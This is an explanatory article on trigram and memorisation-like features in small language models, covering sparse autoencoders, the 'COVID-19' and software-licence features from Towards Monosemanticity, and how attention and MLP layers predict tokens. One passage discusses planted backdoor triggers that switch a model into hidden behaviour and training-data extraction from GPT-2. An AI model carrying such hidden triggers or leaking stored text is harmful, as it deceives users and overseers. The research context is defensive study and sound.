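# Trigram and memorisation-like features in small language models

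## What a trigram feature is, and the terms needed to follow the evidence

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After "COVID-", a good model gives "19" most of the probability. A trigram feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that appears after one short, fixed prefix and raises the probability of one particular continuation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a trigram feature for "COVID-19" in a small model, along with other features that appear only after longer runs of words, such as a line from a software licence.

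The model could be predicting "19" from a general pattern, since a capitalised name and a hyphen often come before a number, or from something closer to a table entry, which pairs this prefix with this number and does nothing else. The output is the same either way, so outputs alone can't show which mechanism produced it. The question is harder for long passages. A model that completes a licence word for word may have stored that text, or it may have learned what usually comes next in a corpus full of copies of it, and it isn't obvious that these are different.

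### Tokens, trigrams and skip-trigrams

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, groups of digits or punctuation marks. The list of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the models Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In those models, "Ralph" is a single token when it follows a space, but at the start of a paragraph it is split into "R" and "alph". Some Arabic letters take two tokens each. The number of tokens in a pattern therefore depends on the tokeniser, and a three-token pattern need not be three words long.

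An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. In a bigram, one token predicts the next, as "Barack" predicts "Obama". In a trigram, the first two tokens, called the prefix, predict the third. If the tokeniser splits "COVID-19" into "COVID", "-" and "19", the hyphen alone is almost no help in predicting "19", because almost anything can follow a hyphen, and the useful information is in the token before it, "COVID".

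Elhage and colleagues use the term skip-trigram for a looser pattern, A … B C, in which an earlier token A and the current token B together raise the probability of C, however far apart A and B are. In one of their examples, "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token together favour "nes" (the Israeli parliament is the Knesset). A skip-trigram built from "COVID", "-" and "19" would raise the probability of "19" even in "COVID rules for the over-", where a true trigram would have no effect.

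### From tokens to a prediction

Transformers are the standard design for language models. The simplest complete transformer has a single layer, made of an attention block and an MLP block. The computation is easiest to follow at one position, such as the hyphen in "COVID-".

The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the embedding, and it has 128 numbers in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. It is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total at each position to which every later component adds its output. At this point, the hyphen's vector contains no information about the word before it.

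Attention supplies that. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head the hyphen's position produces a query vector, and every position up to and including the hyphen produces a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors:

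r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Here A_ij is the weight that position i places on position j, and v_j is the value vector from position j. Multiplying r_i by another matrix gives an update to the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues found heads whose weights depend mainly on relative position, including one that favours the present or the previous token. A head like that can bring information about "COVID" to the hyphen. Attention is the only component of the model that moves information between positions.

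The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then acts on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its own update. The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* has 512 such neurons. Setting negative numbers to zero lets a neuron respond to a conjunction, meaning several conditions that hold at once. Suppose "COVID" before the present token adds 1 to a neuron's input, a hyphen at the present token adds another 1, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The neuron then outputs 0.5 when both tokens are present and zero when only one is.

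Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the residual vector into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are too, apart from a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which most analyses approximate. One term is the direct path, which runs from the embedding W_E to the unembedding W_U without passing through attention or the MLP. Its contribution, given by the product W_U W_E, depends only on the present token, so it can at most approximate bigram statistics.

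When the model predicts "19" after "COVID-", the direct path raises the scores of tokens that usually follow a hyphen, the attention heads can raise the score of "19" based on "COVID", and the MLP can raise it based on the combination of "COVID" and the hyphen. Attention could in principle predict "19" without the MLP, but Bricken and colleagues note that the model uses both in practice.

### Features and superposition

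Many neurons respond to a mix of unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This tends to make it hard to find the part responsible by searching for a neuron that fires on "COVID-" and little else.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations. With 512 neurons, the activity at one position is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed combination of neurons, some with positive weights and others with negative weights. Researchers don't agree on what makes a direction a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but are wary of committing to any. In practice, the term usually means a direction that is active on some recognisable class of inputs.

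A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but kept more of them, at overlapping angles, when they were rarely active.

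The simplest such arrangement puts two features on a single line, pointing in opposite directions. If the first is active at strength 0.8 and the second is off, the stored number is 0.8. Reading out the first feature gives 0.8, and reading out the second gives −0.8, which a ReLU turns into 0, so both readings are correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, the stored number falls to 0.3, and the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. Sharing a dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active together, which almost never happens when features are rare.

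Features for fixed sequences look ideal for this treatment. "COVID-" occupies a tiny share of the positions in any large corpus, and a position that follows "COVID-" cannot also follow another two-token prefix. Bricken and colleagues make a similar point about languages, which are also nearly mutually exclusive. So a network with few neurons might still hold many narrow features, and checking its neurons one by one could miss all of them.

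### The sparse autoencoder

To recover features from superposition, Bricken and colleagues trained a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, or dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In this formula x is the vector of neuron activations at one position, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with its length fixed at one, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i at that position. A second formula computes the strength:

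fᵢ(x) = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ )

The vector wᵢ is row i of the encoder matrix. Its dot product with x − b measures how well the activation matches the pattern for feature i, and the bias cᵢ sets how good the match must be before the feature fires.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction from the first formula. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total feature activity, which favours reconstructions of x that use few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Fixing the length of dᵢ stops the autoencoder from shrinking the penalty by making every fᵢ smaller and every dᵢ longer to compensate.

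Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and varied the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 features. The researcher chooses both the dictionary size and λ, which is relevant to features as narrow as a single phrase. Newer autoencoders change the details. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses JumpReLU, an activation function that outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold, and compares it with a "Matryoshka" version that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Both still represent the activation as a sum of feature directions.

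### Logit weight and ablation

An autoencoder learns only from the model's activations, not its predictions, so a feature could reflect a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. Researchers check for this in two ways.

The logit weight of a feature for a given token is how much the feature, when active, raises or lowers that token's logit. In a one-layer model, we can calculate it by multiplying dᵢ by the MLP's output matrix, applying an approximation to layer normalisation, and multiplying by the unembedding, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between weights matter, and Bricken and colleagues shift the weights to make their median zero. If a feature predicts the end of "COVID-19", the weight for "19" should be much higher than the rest.

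Even then the weight may overstate the feature's influence. The feature's activations may be too small to matter, other features may already have made the token very unlikely, or the approximation to layer normalisation may be poor.

Ablation, the removal of a component to see what changes, addresses these worries more directly. Bricken and colleagues run a text through the model as far as the MLP, compute fᵢ(x), replace x with x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ and run the rest of the model as normal. If the probability of "19" after "COVID-" drops, the feature was helping to produce it. This leaves the rest of x unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Antoun and colleagues instead replace all of x with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus the chosen features. This replacement can itself disrupt the behaviour, so they count a result only if the model still produces the behaviour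 at a rate of at least one half when using the full reconstruction, with no features removed.

### Memorisation and overfitting

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights. Researchers can't read these sequences directly off the weights, so most research tests the model's behaviour instead. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the standard test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model, given p, outputs exactly s when it picks the most probable token at each step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is"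 with those digits, the number is extractable.

In their experiments, s is 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still defines verbatim extraction essentially the same way. In this working sense, verbatim memorisation means exactly reproducing a long passage of training text from its beginning.

A trigram feature cannot meet that standard by itself, because it supplies one token and the test requires fifty correct predictions in a row. A series of long-sequence features, each firing at a different place in the passage, might provide them. A model may also pass the test by correctly guessing a predictable passage, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ask for a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. Failing the test is only weak evidence that a model has not memorised a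 passage, because more context may allow the passage to be extracted. With a 6-billion-parameter model and a sample weighted towards repeated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

Overfitting is different from memorisation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes overfitting as learning the noise in the training data, which leads to poor predictions on new data. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) treats overfitting as sufficient for memorisation but not necessary. For example, a model that can recite the software licence has memorised it, but this improves its predictions on new files that carry the same licence.

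Telling stored text from ordinary prediction matters in practice because stored text can leak. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) recovered a complete 1,450-line source file verbatim from OpenAI's GPT-2. Narrow features also matter for finding planted triggers, which are rare phrases that switch a model into some hidden behaviour. Antoun and colleagues studied models that switch from English to French after one three-word phrase, and found features that picked out the phrase almost perfectly. Removing those features in the attention and MLP blocks rarely stopped the switch.

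## What dictionary learning found in a one-layer language model

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023 to show that a sparse autoencoder could find interpretable features in a language model. The features for fixed sequences were an incidental finding. Bricken and colleagues test a handful of other features in great detail but give the "COVID-19" and software licence features only a few sentences each, so there is less evidence for these two than the paper's overall results might suggest.

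### One model, several dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes scientific papers, code and chat logs. They deliberately used a lot of text for such a small model, on the hypothesis that overtraining would give cleaner features. They also trained a second model, B, which differs from the first, A, only in its random seed, to see whether the same features would form twice.

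The autoencoders were trained on activations from 40 million passages, with 250 positions sampled from each. The dictionaries discussed here, A/0 to A/5, share a sparsity penalty and increase in size. A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384 and A/5 has 131,072. A/4, where the licence features appear, is somewhere between A/2 and A/5 in size. A label such as A/2/12310 means feature 12310 in dictionary A/2.

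All six dictionaries describe the same neurons in the same model, so a feature that appears in A/4 but not in A/0 reflects a more detailed description, not a change in the model.

### From one token to three

The simplest features in the small dictionaries fire on every occurrence of a single token, such as the " P" that begins a word like "Pattern", and on nothing else. This is odd because the direct path already handles predictions that depend only on the present token, so they should not need MLP capacity. Bricken and colleagues think the model has many features for "P", each for a different context, and that a dictionary with few entries merges them. The larger dictionaries do contain separate "P" features. However, some single-token features may not reflect anything the model learned, since many also appeared when the same method was run on a model with randomly shuffled weights.

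Other features respond to a token in a particular context. A/4 has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the". In A/0, one feature responds to "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. A/2 has narrower versions, including one for machine learning that favors "dataset" and "classifier" and one for gravitation and field theory that favors "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

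Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model has a separate feature for "the" in physics at least partly because a dedicated feature can make sharper predictions. If the model instead had one feature for "the" and another for physics, each would add its own contribution to the logits. The total would favour both words that follow "the" and words that are common in physics, including physics words that rarely follow "the".

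Alternatively, the autoencoder may create the combination itself. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one, one for "the" and one for physics. Two separate features would each fire at strength 1, for a total penalised activity of 2. A single feature pointing along the diagonal could reconstruct the same activation at strength √2, about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined feature even when the model stores the two parts separately.

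Both explanations also apply to "COVID-19", where the relevant context is just the previous token. Feature A/2/12310 predicts the "19". Bricken and colleagues describe it as one of several features that seem to implement trigrams. They write that such features "could in principle be implemented with attention alone" but that "in practice the model uses the MLP layer as well".

The dictionary describes only MLP activations, so finding the feature there shows that MLP activity at the hyphen carries information about the sequence, but not how much the prediction depends on that activity. The paper doesn't report how much attention and the MLP each contribute, and if attention already made "19" nearly certain, the MLP's contribution could be small.

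The name "the feature for COVID-19" may also be too narrow. In a one-layer model, any feature can be described by its output as well as its input. For example, the feature for "the" in mathematics fires most strongly on "the" but also on "special" and "this", because noun phrases follow those words too. A/2/12310 might respond to any context where "19" is a good guess, with "COVID-" being the most common. A list of all the positions where it fires, including weak activations, would settle this.

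### The licence phrase and feature splitting

Some features respond to longer sequences, such as "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", standard legal language from the headers of open-source software files. In A/4, a series of features reproduces part of this phrase, each firing at one point and predicting what comes next. Bricken and colleagues call this "apparent memorization" and say it appears only in relatively large dictionaries.

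The reason is probably feature splitting, the paper's term for one feature in a small dictionary becoming several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Its clearest example is base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. A/0 has one base64 feature, A/1 has three and A/2 has many more.

Of the three base64 features in A/1, one fires mostly on letters. Another fires on single digits and predicts another digit much less strongly, because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds to base64 that decodes into ordinary text. The clue was the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. A narrower feature can therefore reflect a real distinction that nobody had thought to look for. However, features don't always split this neatly, and they sometimes merge as well as split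 from one dictionary to the next.

Features that come from a split also point in similar directions. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the features have similar effects on the output. Every base64 feature, for example, has to raise the probability of roughly the same tokens. A small dictionary can then represent the whole group with one direction and lose only a little accuracy.

A licence phrase would come late in this process because it is rare. If a phrase accounted for one position in a million, the 8 billion training activations would contain about 8,000 examples of it, against 8 million for a pattern found at one position in a thousand. If a dictionary entry reduces the autoencoder's loss by about the same amount each time it's needed, the entry for the common pattern reduces the total a thousand times as much. A dictionary with only 512 entries will therefore leave out the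 rare phrase. These frequencies are made up, but the paper's results fit this explanation. Larger dictionaries kept turning up rarer features, and the researchers saw no sign that they had found them all.

A/0 has a feature for text in capitals, which presumably covers the licence phrase too. Someone who looked only at A/0 might conclude that the model recognises capital letters, while A/4 suggests that it has stored part of a legal disclaimer. It is unclear which description is right.

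Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries find a blurred version of it. If so, A/4 is closer to that ideal set. But they also allow that "the correct number of features" may not be well defined. In that case, the licence features are one useful description among several, and it would be a mistake to count them as separate items in the model's memory.

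### A chain that runs through the text

Bricken and colleagues compare the licence features to a finite state automaton, an abstract machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and follows rules for moving between them. In this comparison, a state corresponds to an active feature, and the model moves to the next state by producing a token.

In the smallest example, which has one state, a base64 feature raises the probability of more base64, which makes the same feature fire again. Variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE need two states, a feature that fires on the words in capitals and another that fires on the underscores. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a Harvard thesis that reprints the study, describes a four-state cycle for HTML. One feature fires on the bracket that opens a tag and predicts a tag name, such as "div".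 The next fires on the name and predicts the closing bracket. A third fires on the closing bracket and predicts white space, and a fourth fires on the white space and predicts another opening bracket.

The thesis also labels the licence example a four-state machine, but its states follow one particular string of words rather than a general cycle. Suppose for simplicity that each word in the phrase is one token, and that the text so far ends in "or FITNESS".

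1. A feature specific to this point in the phrase fires and raises the logit of "FOR".
2. The model gives "FOR" a high probability, and the sampling procedure picks it and adds it to the text.
3. The model runs again on the longer text. Attention brings information about "FITNESS" to the new final position, and the MLP combines it with the present token, "FOR". This activates a second feature, which raises "A".
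4. The same thing happens for "PARTICULAR" and then for "PURPOSE", with a different feature active each time.

The only link between the first licence feature and the second is the word "FOR" in the text, so they don't form a circuit in the usual sense. In a circuit, one component passes its output to another through the model's weights within a single run. The licence features can't do this because the model has only one MLP layer, and its attention heads read the token embeddings before the MLP has acted. Whatever the MLP computes at "FITNESS" therefore affects only the prediction at that position.

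The second feature would therefore fire just as strongly if a person had typed "FITNESS FOR", since progress through the phrase is recorded only in the text. The chain should also be fragile, because the second feature loses its trigger if sampling picks a different word at step 2.

Bricken and colleagues point out that training never taught these features to work together. During ordinary training, the next token always comes from the document, whatever the model predicted. The model learned each step separately because each helped it predict a document, and the steps follow one another in generation because the phrase has a fixed order. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own output and features that interact through that output could in principle adapt to each other.

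Bricken and colleagues say that the licence features "seem to functionally memorize" the phrase, which is a claim about behaviour. They connect this to earlier work on toy models that store individual training examples, because the features seem to be roughly on or off and respond to one very specific situation. They also say that the model probably saw the phrase many times, but give no count. The chain covers only part of a seven-word phrase, well short of the 50 tokens that Carlini and colleagues required in their extraction test.

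*Towards Monosemanticity* also suggests a comparison with mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to catch unusual behaviour by noticing when a model produces an output through an unusual internal process. A feature that fires only inside a licence is a mild case, since the model does something there that it does nowhere else. The paper describes it as surprising to find anything so narrow in a model with 512 neurons, and expects such mechanisms to be noisy because they share those neurons with many other features.

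### How far the tests reached

The strongest evidence in the paper concerns four other features, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. For each, Bricken and colleagues checked whether the feature fires only in its context, fires reliably there, has the right effect on predictions, merely duplicates a single neuron, and has a similar counterpart in model B.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the Arabic feature is active. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at strong ones. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with a simple score for Arabic text and 0.91 with the most similar feature in model B. When the researchers forced the feature to its maximum value while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the model switched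 to Arabic script.

They chose these four because simple rules can identify the right contexts, and they acknowledge cherry-picking them. The paper reports no comparable figures for A/2/12310 or the licence features. This is a bit of a pity, because a fixed sequence is even easier to identify than Arabic. A plain text search for "COVID-" would find every position where the feature ought to fire. The Arabic results also show why weak activations matter, since at its lowest activation levels even that well-behaved feature was active mostly on text that wasn't Arabic.

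One of the researchers, working blind, scored a sample of features and neurons from 0 to 14 for interpretability. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. When the team matched each feature in A/1 with its closest counterpart in model B, the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. These results make it less likely that a typical feature is meaningless, but they are only indirect evidence about the COVID and licence features, because they come from A/1 and those features come from larger dictionaries.

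Of the 4,096 features in A/1, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The researchers excluded both groups. They could interpret almost none of the very rare features, and they think the autoencoder's training produces them. A real feature for an uncommon phrase could fire about as rarely, so low frequency alone doesn't show that a feature is an artifact of training. To count as real, a rare feature has to fire in the right places and predict the right token.

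The paper also estimates how much of the MLP's work each dictionary captures. The researchers replace the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compare the damage with what happens when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_rec is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the MLP output, and L_zero is the loss when the MLP output is removed. A/1 recovers 79% of the difference between L_zero and L, and A/5 recovers 94.5%.

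Bricken and colleagues ask readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of features, so each further gain needs more features than the last, and they don't believe that every dictionary feature is clean or interpretable. They add in an appendix that a model without its MLP performs so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison, so the percentages are overestimates. Training a new transformer with a much smaller MLP can give similarly high figures.

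A more basic problem for rare phrases is that the measure averages over all tokens. If a dictionary completely missed the imaginary phrase that occurs at one position in a million, and the loss at those positions rose to a thousand times the average, the overall loss would go up by only about 0.1%. A dictionary could therefore score well without any of the licence features, so A/5's 94.5% is hardly any evidence for or against them.

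### Similar features in other small models

Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, reports in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper that the main results replicate on a different one-layer model. His examples include a feature for "and I", which sounds like a short-sequence feature. But more than half of the features in his dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder weights. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. In such a dictionary, a rarely firing feature is more likely to be an artifact of training than a stored phrase.

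*Reading The Dictionary*, a smaller replication by Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, also had trouble with rare features. They trained their own one-layer model and dictionaries of 512 to about 16,000 features. The number of active features stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so most of the extra entries were dead or nearly so. They also guess that more than half of the features with interpretable activations lacked the matching effects on the output that a trigram feature also needs, though they suspect that errors in their own analysis may be the cause. The features they describe, such as one for Japanese legal terminology, are about topics and languages. They trained their model on about 1.8 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of Anthropic's total, which may have left fewer narrow features to find.

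Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes features from the MLP activations of an eight-layer model. Features in the final layer resemble those in the one-layer model in that they fire in simple situations, often on single tokens, and predict plausible next tokens. Features in earlier layers tend to be more abstract. The listed examples include a layer 6 feature for "sayings, quotes, and slogans", which might relate to stock phrases, but none like the COVID or licence features. The team was mostly looking for features relevant to safety and compares its labels to a biologist's field notes, so the absence of trigram features from the list is weak evidence of how common they are.

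In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Partially Interpretable Features in Italian Small Language Models*, Bondielli, Passaro and Lenci do count features, but only those tied to single tokens. They trained autoencoders on a model with about a billion parameters and found that 12.4% of the features at layer 2 were strongly tied to one token, compared with about 0.5% at layers 8 and 14. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's final-layer result, but Bondielli and colleagues analysed the residual stream, which at layer 2 still contains much of the original token embedding, while Anthropic analysed MLP activations. A similar count of features that need two or three particular tokens in order would show whether there are many like the "COVID-19" feature.

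## How attention and MLP layers can each predict a token from a fixed prefix

Bricken and colleagues say that attention alone could predict the "19" in "COVID-19", yet they found a feature for it in their model's MLP. Building the prediction by hand, first from attention alone and then with an MLP, shows that the two methods produce different errors.

### A trigram from attention alone

Elhage and colleagues analysed small transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. Apart from the calculation of the attention weights, every step in such a model is multiplication by a fixed matrix, so we can multiply the matrices together in advance. In a one-layer model, the logit of a candidate next token c is then

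logit(c) = D(c, b) + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_j O^h(c, t_j)

Here b is the present token, t_j is the token at position j, and A^h_j is the weight that head h places on that position. The direct path is D = W_U W_E. For head h, O^h is the product W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_V produces the value vectors and W_O turns their weighted sum into the head's update. O^h is a table of how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another, which Elhage and colleagues call the OV circuit. The attention weights come from a separate table, the QK circuit, which scores every pairing of a present token with an earlier one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

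The numbers in this example are invented. Assume again that "COVID", "-" and "19" are separate tokens, and suppose only three tokens can follow the hyphen. One head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on "COVID" and 0.1 on the hyphen. Attending to "COVID" adds 5 to the logit of "19", and attending to the hyphen adds nothing.

| Next token | Direct path from "-" | Head | Total logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
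| "19" | 1 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 5.5 | 94% |
| "based" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| "free" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3% |

Without the head, "19" would get about 16%. So attention can make the prediction, and easily.

Whether this is a true trigram depends on what determines the head's attention scores. If the scores depend only on the tokens, the head can attend from the hyphen to "COVID" anywhere earlier in the text, so the pattern is a skip-trigram. If the scores depend only on position, and the head always attends to the previous token, "COVID" has to come directly before the current token, but the current token does not have to be a hyphen. The head then also makes "19" more likely after "COVID vaccine". A head whose scores depend on both token and position comes closer to a true trigram.

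Attention heads can pick out a relative position even when the model labels positions with absolute numbers. Elhage and colleagues explain that if the position vectors are made of sine waves, moving one place along the text rotates the vector. The QK circuit can apply that rotation to match each position with the one before it.

Attention can also predict "19" by copying. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote much of their capacity to raising the probability of tokens that have already appeared, in places where those tokens are plausible. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this. In an article that has already mentioned "COVID-19", such a head could attend from the hyphen to the earlier "19" and make "19" more likely as the next token, without having stored anything about COVID.

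### What one head gets wrong

In the formula above, the current token affects a head's output only through the attention weights. When a head attends to "COVID", the "COVID" column of its OV table determines which next-token logits go up and in what proportion, and the current token can only make the whole effect larger or smaller.

Elhage and colleagues write this as f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), where a is the attended token, b the present token and c the next one. Their example is a head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose "keep" adds 5 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" before weighting, and "in" and "at" each place a weight of 0.8 on "keep". The head then adds 4 to both logits after either word, so it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Lowering the weight from "at" would weaken "at mind" and "at bay" equally.

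They often saw such errors in the heads they examined, and thought the trade was probably worthwhile for the model. They didn't measure how much the errors increased prediction loss. The increase may be small for many phrases, because the direct path can help. "Bay" rarely follows "in", so its logit there may be so low that adding 4 makes little difference. The error matters more when the wrong continuation is already fairly likely.

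"COVID-19" mostly avoids the problem because the head attends to "COVID", the token that singles out "19". The same head could also learn to predict the "2" in "SARS-CoV-2", since "CoV" has its own column in the OV table. The problem arises when the right continuation for one earlier token depends on the present token. If the head also learned "COVID vaccine doses", it would raise the logit of "doses" after "COVID-" and of "19" after "COVID vaccine".

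In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call such patterns "OV-incoherent". They trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up project, explains that a single head can't distinguish the patterns because its OV circuit has only the earlier token, which is half of the information.

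### Two heads that cancel

The Anthropic team didn't at first understand how its toy models solved the task. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (Conerly, Jermyn and Olah, 2023) describes an algorithm that needs only two heads, no matter how many skip-trigrams share the same first token. The paper uses numbered tokens, but the algorithm is easier to follow with the "keep" example.

Two attention heads can together predict a token that depends on an earlier "keep". The predicting head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that should follow it if "keep" came earlier, so "in" raises "mind" and "at" raises "bay". The cancelling head attends to "keep" if it is in the context and adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, the cancelling head attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the predicting head added.

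| Text so far | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | +6 to "mind" | 0 | +6 to "mind" |
| "… in", no "keep" | +6 to "mind" | −6 to "mind" | 0 |
| "keep … at" | +6 to "bay" | 0 | +6 to "bay" |
| "… at", no "keep" | +6 to "bay" | −6 to "bay" | 0 |

This removes the error because the predictions now come from the present token, and "in" and "at" have separate columns in the OV table. "Keep" works as a switch because attention weights sum to one, so a token that attracts most of the weight leaves little for the others.

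The same competition makes it harder to read skip-trigrams straight from the tables. An entry may show that "COVID" makes "19" more likely, but the entry has almost no effect if another token in the text attracts nearly all of the head's attention. A one-layer attention model is therefore not quite a sum of independent skip-trigrams.

The algorithm has limits. If we add "come in handy" to the list, the predicting head must raise both "mind" and "handy" after "in", and both "keep" and "come" must turn off the cancelling head, so the model also promotes "keep in handy". The cancellation also has to be precise. If the cancelling head places only 0.9 of its weight on the present token, it subtracts 5.4 instead of 6, and "mind" gets a small boost after every "in".

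Trained models don't divide the work this neatly either. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah found that each of the two heads handles a different subset of the skip-trigrams. They presented the work as preliminary and were no longer sure that "attention head superposition", the team's name for the earlier result, was the right description.

### What a threshold adds

An MLP can handle "keep in mind" with a single neuron. Suppose each of k required tokens adds 1 to the neuron's input, and the bias subtracts k − 0.5. The output is then

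ReLU(n − k + 0.5)

where n is the number of required tokens present. The earlier "COVID-" example is the case k = 2. With k = 4 the bias is −3.5. A neuron for "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR" (taking each word as one token) gets an input of 4 when all four words are present and outputs 0.5. If one is missing, the input is 3, which is below the threshold, and the output is zero.

One neuron can therefore respond to the combination of "keep" and "in" by making "mind" more likely, while another responds to "keep" and "at" by making "bay" more likely. Neither neuron affects the prediction for the other's pair, so there is no unwanted effect to cancel afterwards.

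A purely linear memory can't make a set of tokens predict something that its members don't predict separately. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) points out that a matrix W applied to the sum of two token vectors gives W(u + v) = Wu + Wv. If "COVID" and the hyphen should each contribute nothing to "19" on their own, then they also contribute nothing together. Making the pair predict "19" therefore requires a nonlinear step, such as an MLP.

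*MeMo* (Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model without that step, in which a matrix directly stores which token follows each run of tokens. If it has stored "in the mathematics and" as a cue for "physics", the prompt "in the mathematics or" still retrieves "physics" with a weight of 0.75, because three of the four tokens match. Zanzotto and colleagues regard this as useful generalisation, but it would be a false positive in a feature meant to detect one exact phrase.

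However, thresholds become less reliable as k, the number of required tokens, grows. Suppose each required token adds between 0.9 and 1.1 to the neuron's input. With five required tokens, a complete match gives at least 4.5 and an incomplete one at most 4.4, so a threshold can still separate them. With six, a complete match can give as little as 5.4 and an incomplete one as much as 5.5, so no threshold separates every case. Real contributions don't have such exact limits, but a neuron that checks many tokens needs less variable inputs than one that checks two.

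A feature that seems to detect a seven-word licence phrase might depend on only two or three of the words. "FITNESS FOR" is probably enough to identify the position in the phrase, and a third word would leave little doubt.

### Getting the earlier tokens to the MLP in order

Attention has to bring the earlier tokens to the MLP. If a head copies the vector for "COVID" unchanged to the hyphen's position, the MLP receives the sum of the two vectors. It would receive the same sum if the hyphen came before "COVID".

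The head can solve this by changing the vector as it moves it. In the model that Bietti and colleagues describe, a previous-token head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, and the result is nearly at right angles to the original. "COVID" as the present token and "COVID" as the previous token then have different vectors in the MLP's input, so a neuron can activate only when the second is present.

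Recognising a longer phrase takes a separate head for each distance, or at least some way to mark the distances. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the last four tokens outputs their average, which has no information about their order. Elhage and colleagues found only a small number of mainly positional heads in their one-layer models, and the one that favours the present or previous token would mix together the tokens of even a two-token prefix.

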